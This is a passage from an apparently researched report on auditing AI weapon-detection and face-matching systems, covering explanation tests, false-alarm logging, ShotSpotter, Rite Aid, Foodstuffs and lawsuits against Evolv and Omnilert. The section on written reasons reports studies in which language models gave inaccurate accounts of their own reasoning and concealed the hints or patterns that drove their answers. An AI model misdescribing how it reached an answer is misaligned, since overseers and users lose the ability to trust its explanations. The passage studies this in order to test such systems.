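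Later researchers questioned how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the results depend partly on the images and task chosen. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that randomising a model from the output end leaves much of its earlier processing intact, so there may be a good reason for a map to stay similar. They concluded that the test is a poor way to rank methods. An auditor can still use the test to raise doubts about a product's heat maps, but passing it shows only that a map depends on what the model has learned. Such a map can still mark the wrong part of the image.

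The box that a detector draws around a gun may not show what caused the flag. A typical object detector learns to draw boxes by copying the ones that people drew on its training images, so it learns to put a box around the gun, whatever evidence it used to detect the gun.

### Background cues

Deletion tests work when somebody already suspects a cause. A cue that nobody has thought of, such as the grey tray in the earlier example, is harder to find and could affect thousands of flags.

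*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case in which an image-recognition program had learned to recognise horses partly from a photographer's copyright notice that appeared in many of the horse pictures. When the researchers added the notice to a picture of a car, the program classified the car as a horse. Zech and colleagues (2018) found a similar problem in software for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. It could identify the hospital system an image came from almost perfectly, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was much more common at one hospital than another. In most of their comparisons, the software did worse on X-rays from hospitals that weren't in its training data.

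Gun-detection software may learn to recognize the grip as well as the gun, because pictures of people with guns usually show a hand gripping something at a certain angle. This is one way the inspector general's account could be true, though no public evidence shows that it is. An auditor with the supplier's test images could check for this by painting out the guns and leaving the hands. If many of the edited images still score highly, the software relies heavily on hands, and the school should expect false alarms when people hold phones or drinks cans.

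Relying on context is sometimes reasonable. A human guard would also worry more about an object that somebody is gripping like a pistol. A cue becomes a problem when it was reliable in the training images but isn't in the building, as with the trays, or when it causes false alarms mainly for certain people.

An auditor can look for unknown cues by comparing the average score for harmless images by camera, time of day, scanner model and tray type, and investigating any group that scores unusually high. Lapuschkin's team also sorted large numbers of heat maps into clusters, which can make a strange pattern like the copyright notice stand out. But it's unwise to rely on heat maps alone. When Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained models to depend on a planted cue, the explanation methods they tried were ineffective at revealing it to people who didn't already know what it was, especially if the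 cue was subtle, such as background blur. Some of the methods also pointed to planted cues that a model was not using. It is often better to search the training images, but only the supplier has those.

### How software writes a reason

A written reason may come from a fixed template that inserts the category and the camera's location, in which case it is no more informative than a label. Newer products can use a vision-language model, which accepts an image and produces text. One part of the model turns the image into a long series of numbers. Another part, a language model, uses those numbers and the user's question to generate an answer one word or part of a word at a time, based on what is likely to come next.

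Developers train the language model to write sentences that resemble good descriptions of the training images. This training doesn't require a sentence to record which numbers raised the score. If a separate detector raised the flag and the language model wrote its sentence afterwards, the sentence may be only a plausible guess based on the same image, with no connection to the detector's calculation.

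Even when a model explains its own answer, it can misdescribe how it reached that answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. The model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the textbook method of carrying the one. The answer and the arithmetic in the explanation were correct, but the model had not used that method.

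Other researchers have tested written reasons by planting a cause and checking whether it appears in the model's explanation. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models a series of multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, this time adding hints to the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

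Barez and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a model, and that researchers should check it by intervening on the model's inputs or internal workings. METR, an American research organisation, is more optimistic, reporting in August 2025 that when a hint was too complicated for the model to use without written steps, those steps nearly always revealed the hint. This is encouraging for software that has to work through long problems, but less helpful for screening, because a model can recognise a gun-shaped object in an image without writing anything.

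Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with images. Vision-language models rarely mentioned subtle biases that came from an image, but more often mentioned explicit ones that came from the text of a question. The models in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages do not apply to current products, but an operator can use the same method to test any product it is considering.

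### A baggage scanner that answers in words

In *STING-BEE*, Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) describe what they call the first visual AI assistant designed for baggage X-rays. A user can ask it to identify the prohibited items in a bag, locate them, or describe the whole scan.

To train it, the researchers packed and scanned bags according to a protocol that specified the item, its position and what lay over it, so the packing record supplied an accurate caption for each image. This is an advantage over asking a general-purpose model to caption the X-rays, because in the examples they show, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro missed the threats and another model described the baggage scans as medical ones. The researchers did use GPT-4 to help turn the finished captions into questions and answers.

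The main experiments measure whether STING-BEE's answers are correct, not whether they identify what caused it to classify a bag as a threat.

| Task | STING-BEE's result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about scans, all types | 52.8% correct |
| Multiple-choice questions classed as misleading | 27.8% correct |
| Locating items in scans from other datasets, lenient standard | 21.5% correct |
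| Locating items in scans from other datasets, strict standard | 8.7% correct |

STING-BEE did better than the other models in the comparison, but on misleading questions it scored barely above the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. A reviewer who asks a leading question about a harmless bag might therefore get a misleading answer.

Of STING-BEE's 30,044 training images, 29,444 contained a threat. The researchers wrote the same number of full descriptions as training examples, so STING-BEE apparently learned to describe bags only from those that contained a threat. At an airport, almost every bag is harmless, so before using such a system, an operator should find out how often it describes a threat that isn't there.

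Velayudhan and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes confuses similar tools or reports one threat and misses another in the same bag. They argue that this matters less in practice because identifying any threat is enough to flag the bag. Their argument holds for the flag, but errors in the sentence still matter because a guard may treat it as a list of what to look for. Guards should search the whole bag whatever the sentence mentions.

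An auditor could test faithfulness by repacking a bag. One of the training captions describes pliers in the middle of a bag, covered by hangers and cables. Suppose STING-BEE classifies that bag as a threat and its output gives the pliers as the reason. The auditor removes only the pliers and scans the bag again. If the model still classifies the bag as a threat, the pliers were not necessary for the flag. If the output also still mentions pliers, it is not a reliable description of the bag. The auditor then puts the pliers back and takes out the cables. If the bag now passes, the cables helped cause the flag, and the original output left out part of the reason. As with the laptop, the auditor should repeat each step with several bags before drawing a conclusion.

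### What the supplier has to provide

An operator can do the rescanning tests without anyone's permission, unless its contract forbids them. The other checks depend increasingly on the supplier.

| Check | What it can establish | What the supplier must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the box with an independent search | Whether the box usually marks the right place | Nothing |
| Remove or swap the item and rescan | Whether that item made the difference for that person | Nothing |
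| Staged trial in front of a camera | Which of the chosen features raise flags in that scene | Scores for every pass, if flags are rare |
| Alter the stored image | Which part of the original image raised the score | The original file, the old software version and a way to run images through it |
| Alter the image or bag and compare the written reason | Whether the sentence and the flag depend on the same thing | The same, or nothing if the operator can rescan the real bag |
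| Randomise the model | Whether its heat maps depend on what it has learned | Its own engineers' time, or the model itself |
| Search for background cues | Whether an irrelevant feature affects many flags | Large sets of images with scores, and ideally the training images |

Most of this testing does not require the supplier to reveal how its model works. For the image tests, the supplier could keep the software on its own computer and let an auditor submit altered pictures and read the scores. Unlimited access could help someone defeat the system, so the sessions should be supervised and the detailed results kept confidential. The operator can still publish whether the tests supported the stated reason.

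For any flag that leads to a search or a call to the police, the contract should require the supplier to keep the original image or clip, the score, the sensitivity setting and a working copy of the software version used. Without these, an investigator can only ask the supplier what happened and cannot check the answer.

Public investigations may not fill the gap. Maryland's study of school weapons detection could include tests like these, but the information it collects is not a public record under the law quoted in the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Interim Report 2025* (2025). A school outside the study would have to rely on whatever the final report includes, or run its own trial with 20 volunteers and bags of crisps as test objects.

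## What false alarm records can and cannot show

Operators use trials like these to explain single flags. To find out how often a system is wrong over a year, they rely on what staff write down after each flag, and honest guards can describe the same flag differently.

### What counts as a false alarm

If a scanner flags a pupil and a search of her bag finds only a laptop, different guards could log the alarm differently. One would log a false alarm because the pupil had no weapon. Another would log a nuisance alarm, a term security staff often use when a sensor responds to a real object that turns out to be harmless. A third, who thinks the scanner is meant to select which bags to open, would log correct operation.

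The error rate can change greatly depending on whether a flag caused by a harmless object counts as a false alarm. Suppose the scanner flags 300 of the 1,000 pupils who arrive one morning. One has a knife, 297 have laptops, bottles or similar objects, and guards find nothing on the other two that could explain the flag. Counting the flags caused by harmless objects gives 299 false alarms, while excluding them gives two.

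| What the school counts as a false alarm | False alarms | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag without a weapon | 299 | 29.9% |
| Only flags that no object explains | 2 | 0.2% |
| Nothing, because the scanner worked as designed | 0 | 0% |

Families can use only the first rate to judge how likely a harmless pupil is to be searched. The second may help an engineer, since unexplained flags can point to a fault.

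Richard Henry, the Maryland inspector general who investigated the Kenwood incident, said of Omnilert's software in a radio interview, "We found that this system works 100% of the time." Omnilert quotes him on its website. The remark makes sense if "works" means that the software sends a picture whenever it detects something like a gun, and a person then looks at it. School officials seem to have used a similar standard when they said the software was working as intended, according to The Baltimore Banner, after it flagged Taki Allen. The 100% can't be precision, because reviewers dismissed about 96% of the flags. It can't be a detection rate either without a test for missed guns, and Omnilert cites none.

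The dismissed flags included flags for police officers, props for school plays and a game called Senior Assassin, in which pupils hunt each other with toy guns. The software correctly identified the officers' pistols as guns but mistook the toys for real ones. A log that records both kinds of flag as "dismissed" can't show how often the software mistakes other things for guns.

Guards can avoid arguments over what counts as a false alarm by recording what they found and leaving the classification until later. An auditor can apply any definition to an entry that reads "laptop, no weapon", but can do much less with one that reads only "false alarm".

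### What to log for each flag

| Field | What to record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the system raised the flag, and when each later step happened | Find delays and missed messages |
| Device | The scanner or camera, and its entrance | Find a faulty or badly placed one |
| Software version and sensitivity setting | The values at the moment of the flag | Avoid mixing results from different versions or settings |
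| Image or signal | The original file and its score | Ask someone else to judge the flag again |
| Stated reason | Exactly what the reviewer saw | Compare it with the item found |
| Reviewer | A staff number | See whether outcomes depend on who was on duty |
| Decision | Cancelled, searched, waved through or reported to the police | Separate checked flags from unchecked ones |
| Search result | How far the search went, and whether it found a threat | Judge how much "nothing found" is worth |
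| Item found | The object, in ordinary words | Apply any definition of a false alarm |
| Force used | Any restraint, physical contact or drawn weapon, and who was responsible | Measure the harm that false alarms cause |
| Time to clearance | Minutes from the flag until the person was free to go | Measure the cost to the people stopped |
| Demographic data | Preferably totals for each group, without names | Compare false alarm rates between groups |

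The operator also needs a count of everyone who passed each device, flagged or not. Recording a separate time for each step matters most when something goes wrong. At Kenwood, the recorded times showed that the reviewers had cancelled the flag well before the principal reported it.

Few schools could complete every field by hand. At Baltimore City's flag rate, each school would write about 156 entries every morning. At 20 seconds each, they would take a guard 52 minutes. The system should fill in the time, device, version, setting, image and stated reason automatically, and the guard should need only a tap or two to record the outcome. Software could then pick one flag in ten at random for a full entry. Any flag that leads to force, a call to the police or the discovery of a weapon should also get a full entry.

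Recording demographic data reduces pupils' privacy. A guard's guess at a pupil's ethnicity may be wrong, and a database linking children's names to their ethnicity and to searches could harm them if it leaked. A safer method is to post observers at the entrances for two weeks each term. They would count how many pupils from each apparent group arrive and how many the scanner flags, and keep only the totals. The school would need a voluntary survey for medical implants and other things that observers can't see.

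### Disposition codes and second opinions

A guard with a queue to clear needs a short list of outcomes to choose from. For a weapons scanner, seven codes would cover nearly everything:

- Threat found
- Real weapon carried by someone allowed to have it
- Harmless item that probably caused the flag
- Full search, with nothing found to explain the flag
- Partial search, no threat found
- No search
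- Test item

Guards will be most reluctant to use the codes for partial and missing searches. If managers punish them for using these codes, they will record full searches that never happened. The list can also include "other" if guards have to add a note when they choose it. If guards use "other" often, the operator should rewrite the list.

An auditor can check the entries by drawing a random sample of flags and asking two people to code each one from the video, without seeing the guard's code or each other's. If they agree with each other but not with the guard, the guard's entry is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, the definitions may be too vague, and Cohen's kappa, described earlier, measures how serious the problem is.

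Suppose guards log 10,000 flags and mark 200 of them "no search". In a random sample of 200 flags, the two coders agree that guards made no search in 60, or 30%. This suggests that guards skipped about 3,000 searches in total, or between about 2,400 and 3,600 after allowing for sampling error. The operator can no longer claim that 9,800 searches found no weapon, because about 2,800 of them probably never took place.

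### Comparing groups and entrances

Differences between groups can be real and still have a cause that the totals hide. In this invented school, 2,000 pupils use two entrances.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| North entrance | 320 of 800 flagged (40%) | 80 of 200 flagged (40%) |
| South entrance | 40 of 200 flagged (20%) | 160 of 800 flagged (20%) |
| Both entrances | 360 of 1,000 flagged (36%) | 240 of 1,000 flagged (24%) |

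At each entrance, the scanner flags both groups at the same rate. Group A still gets 50% more searches than group B, because most of its pupils use the north entrance, where the flag rate is higher. The school should fix this whether or not anyone intended it. Staff can first compare the two scanners' settings and software versions. If those match, they can swap the scanners for a week. If the higher rate moves with the scanner, the equipment is probably at fault. If it stays at the north entrance, the cause is more likely to be the location or what those pupils carry.

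The school should also compare what guards do after a flag. If two groups carry the same laptops but guards pat down one group more often, the scanner didn't cause that difference.

### Why a log cannot reveal misses

Even a perfect log leaves out misses, because guards don't normally search people the scanner has cleared.

Baltimore City's school scanners raise about 4,200 flags a day, which would come to about 756,000 over 180 school days. Proper bag checks, at 30 seconds each, would take 6,300 hours. The scanners cost more than $5 million to install and found no weapons in the last full school year. The schools' chief of staff, Alison Perkins-Cohen, said the system "seems to be serving as a deterrent", but Councilman Mark Conway was concerned about missed weapons, according to CBS News.

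The district's log can't settle the disagreement, any more than the Granite district's records could in Utah.

Some misses are discovered in other ways, for example when staff find a knife in a locker or a pupil uses one in a fight. The operator should record these cases and check what the scanner did when the weapon came in. These cases give only a minimum count of misses, because a pupil who brings a knife and takes it home unnoticed leaves no evidence.

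Random searches of unflagged people provide better evidence, but less than most people would expect. Suppose a school system records 1,000,000 entries in a year. Its scanners flag 300,000, and guards search every flagged pupil and find 30 weapons. A computer also picks 1% of the 700,000 unflagged pupils at random, and guards search those 7,000 and find nothing.

If the scanners missed one weapon, there is a 99% chance that the random searches missed it too. If the scanners missed M weapons, the chance that the searches missed them all is about 0.99^M. The largest number that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level comes from:

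0.99^M = 0.05

M = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99), or about 298

The scanners could therefore have missed about 300 weapons while finding 30, a detection rate of 9%. Picking 30% of pupils at random would have found about 30% of the weapons, so these records can't rule out that the scanners did worse than chance. The table shows how many random searches would be needed to support a stronger claim, if none of them found a weapon.

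| Claim about the detection rate | Number of misses to rule out | Random searches needed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30%, as good as chance | 71 or more | About 29,000 |
| At least 50% | 31 or more | About 64,000 |
| At least 90% | 4 or more | About 369,000 |

To claim a 90% detection rate, guards would have to search more than half of the pupils the scanners had cleared, which would defeat the purpose of having scanners. Seeded tests can support the same claim, for the kind of item tested, with 29 independent passes and no misses.

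The 7,000 searches still suggest that fewer than about 1 in 2,300 unflagged pupils had a weapon, which seeded tests can't show. They could also turn up a kind of weapon that nobody thought to include in the tests. An operator that can do both should use seeded tests to measure the scanner and random searches to learn what people bring. It should also give random searches their own code in the log, so that nobody later counts them as flags.

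### When most outcomes are missing

Chicago's police used ShotSpotter, a network of microphones meant to detect gunfire. Software flags a sound, the supplier's staff listen to the recording, and the police go to the location if the staff think they hear a shot. ShotSpotter's records have had an unusually thorough public audit, although the system does not screen people or bags.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 of these confirmed flags, from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them (9.1%). They recorded no disposition for 8,346 flags, and another 29,480 had the code 19-P ("Other Miscellaneous Incident-Other Police Service"). Only about a quarter of the flags had a more informative disposition.

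The records don't show that 91% of the flags were false alarms, because someone may fire a gun and leave nothing that officers can find in the dark. The 19-P code also covers both an hour's search for shell casings and a quick look out of a car window. The true share of flags caused by gunfire could be close to 9% or far higher.

Deborah Witzburg, who oversaw the audit, said it was about "operational value" rather than technological accuracy, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General. The 9.1% is more useful for that purpose because it means that about ten in eleven police responses produced no recorded evidence of a gun crime. But it leaves out some possible benefits. ShotSpotter said its product saved lives by sending officers to crimes as they happened, and then-mayor Lori Lightfoot called the technology and the police support centres that used it "a lifesaver" (Babwin, 2021,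 *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*). An officer who reaches a wounded person sooner may save a life without finding any more evidence. An auditor would need arrival times and medical outcomes to test that claim.

The auditors also could match only 1,056 flags to a report of officers stopping someone. For 843 of these, officers had typed just the last five digits of a ten-digit event number, and the auditors had to reconstruct the rest. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but matched no flag. A system that copied each flag's number into every later report would prevent most of these matching problems.

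Some of the unmatched reports mentioned how often ShotSpotter raised flags in an area rather than a particular flag. The auditors found that officers had used that frequency to help justify stopping people or patting them down. False alarms that nobody identifies add to a neighbourhood's count and can become a reason to search the people who live there.

Chicago had extended its ShotSpotter contract to August 2023 before the audit appeared, and it kept the system for about three years afterwards. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned against ShotSpotter, ended the service in September 2024.

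Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, kept similarly poor records of the face matching it used in hundreds of shops until 2020. The FTC (2023) alleged that staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of the flags between December 2019 and July 2020, although company policy required one for every flag. The chain's first system had no way to record outcomes. Rite Aid settled the complaint, so no court ruled on the allegations.

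Missing outcomes leave a wide range of possible error rates. Suppose a shop has 3,000 flags, and staff record outcomes for 1,000 of them and mark 400 of those as bad matches. The share of all flags that were false could be anywhere from 13%, if every unrecorded match was correct, to 80%, if every one was wrong. The 40% rate among recorded outcomes is a good estimate only if staff were equally likely to record correct and bad matches, and they may have been more likely to record a mistake that led to an argument.

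The FTC also identified probable false alarms by looking for matches that made no sense geographically. One photograph produced more than 900 flags in over 130 shops within five days. Another, uploaded in the Bronx, produced over 1,000 flags, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of that photograph's flags, and marked all of those as bad matches. More than 2,000 flags matched someone who was also flagged in a distant place so soon before or after that one person was unlikely to have caused both flags. An operator with several sites can automate this check, but it finds only the most obvious errors and would miss a customer whom the software mistakes for a local shoplifter.

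Even the recorded outcomes were weak evidence. Staff had no training in comparing faces, and the company did not require them to check identification before asking someone to leave. They generally couldn't see the system's confidence scores either. Most watchlist entries had no full name, so staff couldn't check a match by asking the person's name.

The FTC also looked for unequal treatment by Rite Aid's face recognition system without using any record of customers' race. It compared shops by local population and found that low-scoring matches, which were more likely to be wrong, were significantly more common where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. Matches to people with typically feminine first names also tended to score lower. These comparisons avoid collecting sensitive data, but they can't show the error rate for any group, since a shop's customers may differ from the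 people who live nearby.

### A supermarket trial with better records

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, tried face matching in 25 shops from February to September 2024 while the country's Privacy Commissioner ran an inquiry. The system scanned nearly 226 million faces, counting repeat visits, and raised 1,742 flags. Staff confirmed 1,208 of them, or 69%, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* (2025). The commissioner found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act, largely because of its safeguards, but wanted improvements before Foodstuffs made the system permanent or expanded it.

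The records were far more complete than in the other two cases, although each organisation had its own idea of an outcome.

| System | Flags without a usable outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter in Chicago | About 75% | No disposition, or a catch-all code |
| Rite Aid | About 67% | Staff did not record an outcome |
| Foodstuffs | About 6% | Unclear or incomplete notes |

*Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen's article for a civil liberties group, quotes the commissioner's report as estimating that verification failed in up to 13 cases. In these, staff either approached someone without the required check by two people or learned afterwards that they had the wrong person. The notes on another 104 cases didn't make clear whether the match was right, whether staff had approached the person, or both. Sagen counts all 117 as failures,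 which goes further than the evidence. But nobody can show that they weren't, so the unclear notes leave a failure rate that could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 7% of flags. RNZ, the public broadcaster, reported that staff had approached nine people after misidentifying them and asked two of them to leave.

The flag records also couldn't show whether the shops became safer. Foodstuffs hired an outside evaluator, who estimated that face matching had reduced serious harm by 16% during the trial and prevented about 115 incidents. This method can measure a benefit without a count of the banned customers the cameras missed, but it needs a good estimate of what would have happened without the cameras. Foodstuffs had planned to compare the 25 shops with others that had no face matching, but the comparison shops reported less data as the trial went on, so the evaluator compared changes over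 time instead. Sagen reports from the inquiry that the evaluator also thought the system had probably made staff more likely to approach someone wrongly, because they were approaching more people overall.

Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*, written before the privacy commissioner's findings, reported that the company had gathered no evidence on whether its use of the technology was racially discriminatory. After the inquiry, the commissioner said he expected the company to monitor how skin tone affected both accuracy and staff responses, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025).

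According to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the company has raised the match threshold from 90% to 93%, slightly above the 92.5% that the commissioner recommended. Each shop has its own watchlist, which prevents the long-distance matches that Rite Aid had. Staff review the watchlist every quarter and can remove photographs that cause too many false alarms. The higher threshold should reduce false alarms but increase misses, which Foodstuffs could measure only with a seeded test.

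Foodstuffs deletes the image behind each flag at midnight and keeps the flag's other details for three years so that it can audit them. Deleting the images protects customers, most of whom have no reason to expect a shop to store their faces. But an auditor who arrives the next day can't compare the two faces to judge whether the match was correct. Foodstuffs could reduce this problem without keeping images longer. Each evening, before the deletion, two trained people who had no part in the original decisions could judge a random sample of the day's matches and save only their answers.

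## Who answers for a flag nobody can explain

Even complete records may show what happened after a flag but not what caused it. Suppose a scanner that did well in independent tests flags a man at a stadium. Guards search him and find nothing unusual, and the supplier's engineers can't explain why the scanner flagged him. Although nobody decided to flag this man in particular, people decided to buy the scanner, choose its setting and search whoever it flagged, and he can ask them to justify those decisions.

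### Decisions that people can explain

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What they should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the system | The operator's managers, or lawmakers who require one | Independent test results, and the alternatives they considered |
| Setting the sensitivity | The operator, often on the supplier's advice | Both error rates at that setting, and who approved it |
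| Deciding what a flag permits | The operator and the police | A written rule that limits the response to what the flags' precision can justify |
| Reviewing the flag | The operator's or supplier's reviewers | What they saw, what they decided and when |
| Repairing the harm | The operator, and sometimes the supplier | What they told the flagged person and what they offered |

People who sue over these systems tend to divide the blame in similar ways. Ehni Ler Htoo, the student injured in the 2022 stabbing in Utica, sued four parties a year later, according to Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS’ new weapons detectors* (2023). He alleged that Evolv and its contractor had deceived the school district about the scanner and trained its users badly, that the district had bought the scanner without researching it or the alternatives, and that the city had failed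 to make sure its police operated it properly. He can argue most of this without knowing why the scanner missed the knife, but he may still have to show that one of these failures let the knife through.

The rule on what a flag permits deserves more attention. When precision is low, a flag justifies a bag check but not a drawn gun, yet people can drop the doubt about a flag as they pass it on. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, the principal at Kenwood High School messaged the school's police officer that the object might not be a weapon, but the officers who arrived minutes later were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Standard wording for every message about a flag would help. It could state that the flag came from software, whether reviewers have cancelled it, and how many of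 the last hundred such flags were for real guns.

### Whether those answers are enough

A full explanation of the Kenwood flag would not have protected Taki Allen. The district's reviewers rejected the flag from the picture alone, and investigators could trace the principal's later mistake without knowing what the software had reacted to. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes one of the poorly understood drugs that London describes still has to answer for the choice of drug, the dose and the follow-up.

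These answers are less help to the man at the stadium. If the scanner flags him again at the next match, the operator can apologise but can't tell him what to leave at home. If he suspects the scanner reacts to his religious dress, nobody can confirm it or rule it out in his case. Tests on volunteers could show whether the scanner flags people in similar dress more often, which would help the operator fix the problem but wouldn't explain why the scanner flagged this man.

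Everyone may have acted reasonably. The operator may have bought a well-tested scanner, used the recommended setting and trained its guards, and the man may still trip and break his wrist as they lead him aside. If he can claim compensation only by proving that someone was careless, he gets nothing. Yet the operator could have predicted the injury, though not who would suffer it. A scanner that raises 500 false alarms at each of 20 events a year raises 10,000 a year. If one in 10,000 ends in an injury, the operator should expect about one injury a year. The operator therefore has good reason to promise compensation regardless of fault, and to count that cost when it decides whether the scanner is worth having.

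For a short bag check, clear responsibility for each decision is probably enough, provided that the operator investigates when the system keeps flagging the same person. Even if the operator chose its software carefully, clear responsibility is not enough for a face match or a behaviour flag, because a search can't show whether either is correct.

### The FTC's order against Evolv

The FTC held Evolv to account for what it had told customers. A federal court in Massachusetts entered the agreed order on 5 December 2024, and Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), permanently bars Evolv from making misleading or unsupported claims about any of its products. It lists ten subjects, including:

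- how well a product detects weapons and ignores harmless belongings
- its accuracy, false alarm rate, speed and labour costs, including comparisons with metal detectors
- tests and their results
- its use of algorithms or artificial intelligence

The order requires Evolv to have evidence for a claim at the time it makes the claim. Qualified people must have gathered and assessed that evidence objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as reliable. Evolv would struggle to meet that standard with a report like the one on the 2021 stadium test, which its own staff helped edit. But the order does not set a minimum detection rate, and it does not require Evolv to publish its evidence or explain its flags.

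Evolv told NBC Chicago that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products, and noted that it had paid nothing (*Settlement approved with weapons detector company FTC alleged deceived customers*). The case was about marketing, but the complaint also alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect some weapons.

The order also gave some schools, but not stadiums or hospitals, 60 days to cancel their contracts, owing only the fees already due when the cancellation took effect. Schools and districts qualified if they had signed up between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, unless they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after they began using the first ones. Most of the excluded schools had presumably had a chance to see how the scanners performed.

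Blad (2026) reports in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* that Evolv offered 65 districts the chance to cancel and that five accepted. The other 60 may have been satisfied, but some may have kept the scanners because they had already paid most of the cost or had no replacement.

Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the FTC's case against Evolv but thought the agency had no power to give schools a right to cancel their contracts. The FTC had sued under a section of its governing law that allows injunctions, and in 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section doesn't let the agency recover money for consumers. Holyoak argued that the contracts ran for several years with no right to cancel, so letting schools stop paying amounted to rewriting the contracts and giving refunds. As she describes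 it, her colleague Andrew Ferguson thought the cancellation right counted as an injunction because it stopped Evolv from still benefiting from contracts it had won by misleading people. Evolv consented to the order, so the court's approval doesn't settle who was right. A school that wants to be sure it can cancel should therefore get that right in its contract.

### Two lawsuits against Omnilert

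Omnilert faces one lawsuit over a false alarm and another over a missed detection. The table summarises the allegations in both. It draws on *Omnilert*, published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, whose lawyers represent the Kenwood students, and on NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*.

| | Kenwood High School, Maryland | Antioch High School, Tennessee |
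|---|---|---|
| Filed | 17 November 2026, Circuit Court for Baltimore County | 1 May 2026, Davidson County Circuit Court |
| Who is suing | Taki Allen and the three friends who were with him | Antonyous Henin, a student injured in the January 2025 shooting |
| Defendants | Omnilert, Baltimore County, its school board, and individual school and police officials | Omnilert and System Integrations, the installer |
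| Main claims against Omnilert | Negligence in providing its service | Product liability, negligent misrepresentation and breach of consumer protection law |
| Main claims against the others | Unlawful stops and searches, and inadequate procedures for false alarms | Negligent installation, configuration, testing and maintenance |
| What they want | Damages, and a ban on this and comparable software until the county and its schools have adequate procedures | Damages, including triple damages under the consumer protection law |

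By late November 2026, no court had ruled on the allegations in either case. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, Omnilert said it was reviewing the complaint in the Kenwood case and would respond in court, while the school district and police declined to comment.

IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that the Kenwood defendants include Eric Knox, the district's head of school safety, although he was one of the three people who correctly cancelled the flag. An official who judges a picture correctly can still be responsible for the procedures for handling the flag. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that the county's system produces 12 false positives a day. If those flags all reach the district and are spread evenly over its 165 schools, each school gets one about every two weeks. At that rate, the district should have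 expected principals to receive false alarms regularly and planned for someone to overlook a cancellation.

In 2025 Omnilert said that its involvement "concluded" once the flag was marked as resolved, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. After the students sued, it said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Omnilert thus places responsibility on the people who acted after the cancellation, and the timeline partly supports this. But Omnilert's own reviewers had forwarded the picture. If the company also designed the notifications in which the principal overlooked the cancellation, its responsibility did not end when the district's reviewers cancelled the flag.

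The police may have to answer for more than relying on a bad report. In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, Kelleher reports that Len Kamdang, another of the students' lawyers, says all the officers had photographs of one of the boys holding a bag of crisps, and that the case is about people who "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". Simpson reports that, according to the complaint, the responding officers had not seen the cancellation. Because reviewers had already cancelled this flag, the court may never have to decide whether an unexplained flag can justify a search, a question the Supreme Court has decided for a trained dog's signal.

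Responsibility in the Antioch case depends largely on where the gun was. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said after the shooting that the weapon was not visible to the cameras and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized", according to Futurism, a technology news site. But the complaint quotes a school district spokesman as saying the gunman wasn't close enough to the camera for an accurate reading. If the cameras couldn't see the gun, the questions are who chose which areas to cover and what Omnilert had told the district about the gaps. If they could see it but it was too small in the picture, the software's range matters too. The stored video and a test with an inert gun at the same spot could help show whether the gun was visible.

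Henin's lawyers argue that Omnilert knew, or should have known, that camera placement, distance, angle and lighting could all prevent detection. They cite its website, where Omnilert allegedly removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" and added a warning about false alarms after the shooting. According to NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*, the complaint treats these changes as confirmation that Omnilert already knew about the limits. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because Omnilert may have learned about them from the shooting, and American courts often refuse to treat later safety improvements as proof of earlier fault. Test results from before the sale would be better evidence of what Omnilert knew.

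### What a SAFETY Act designation covers

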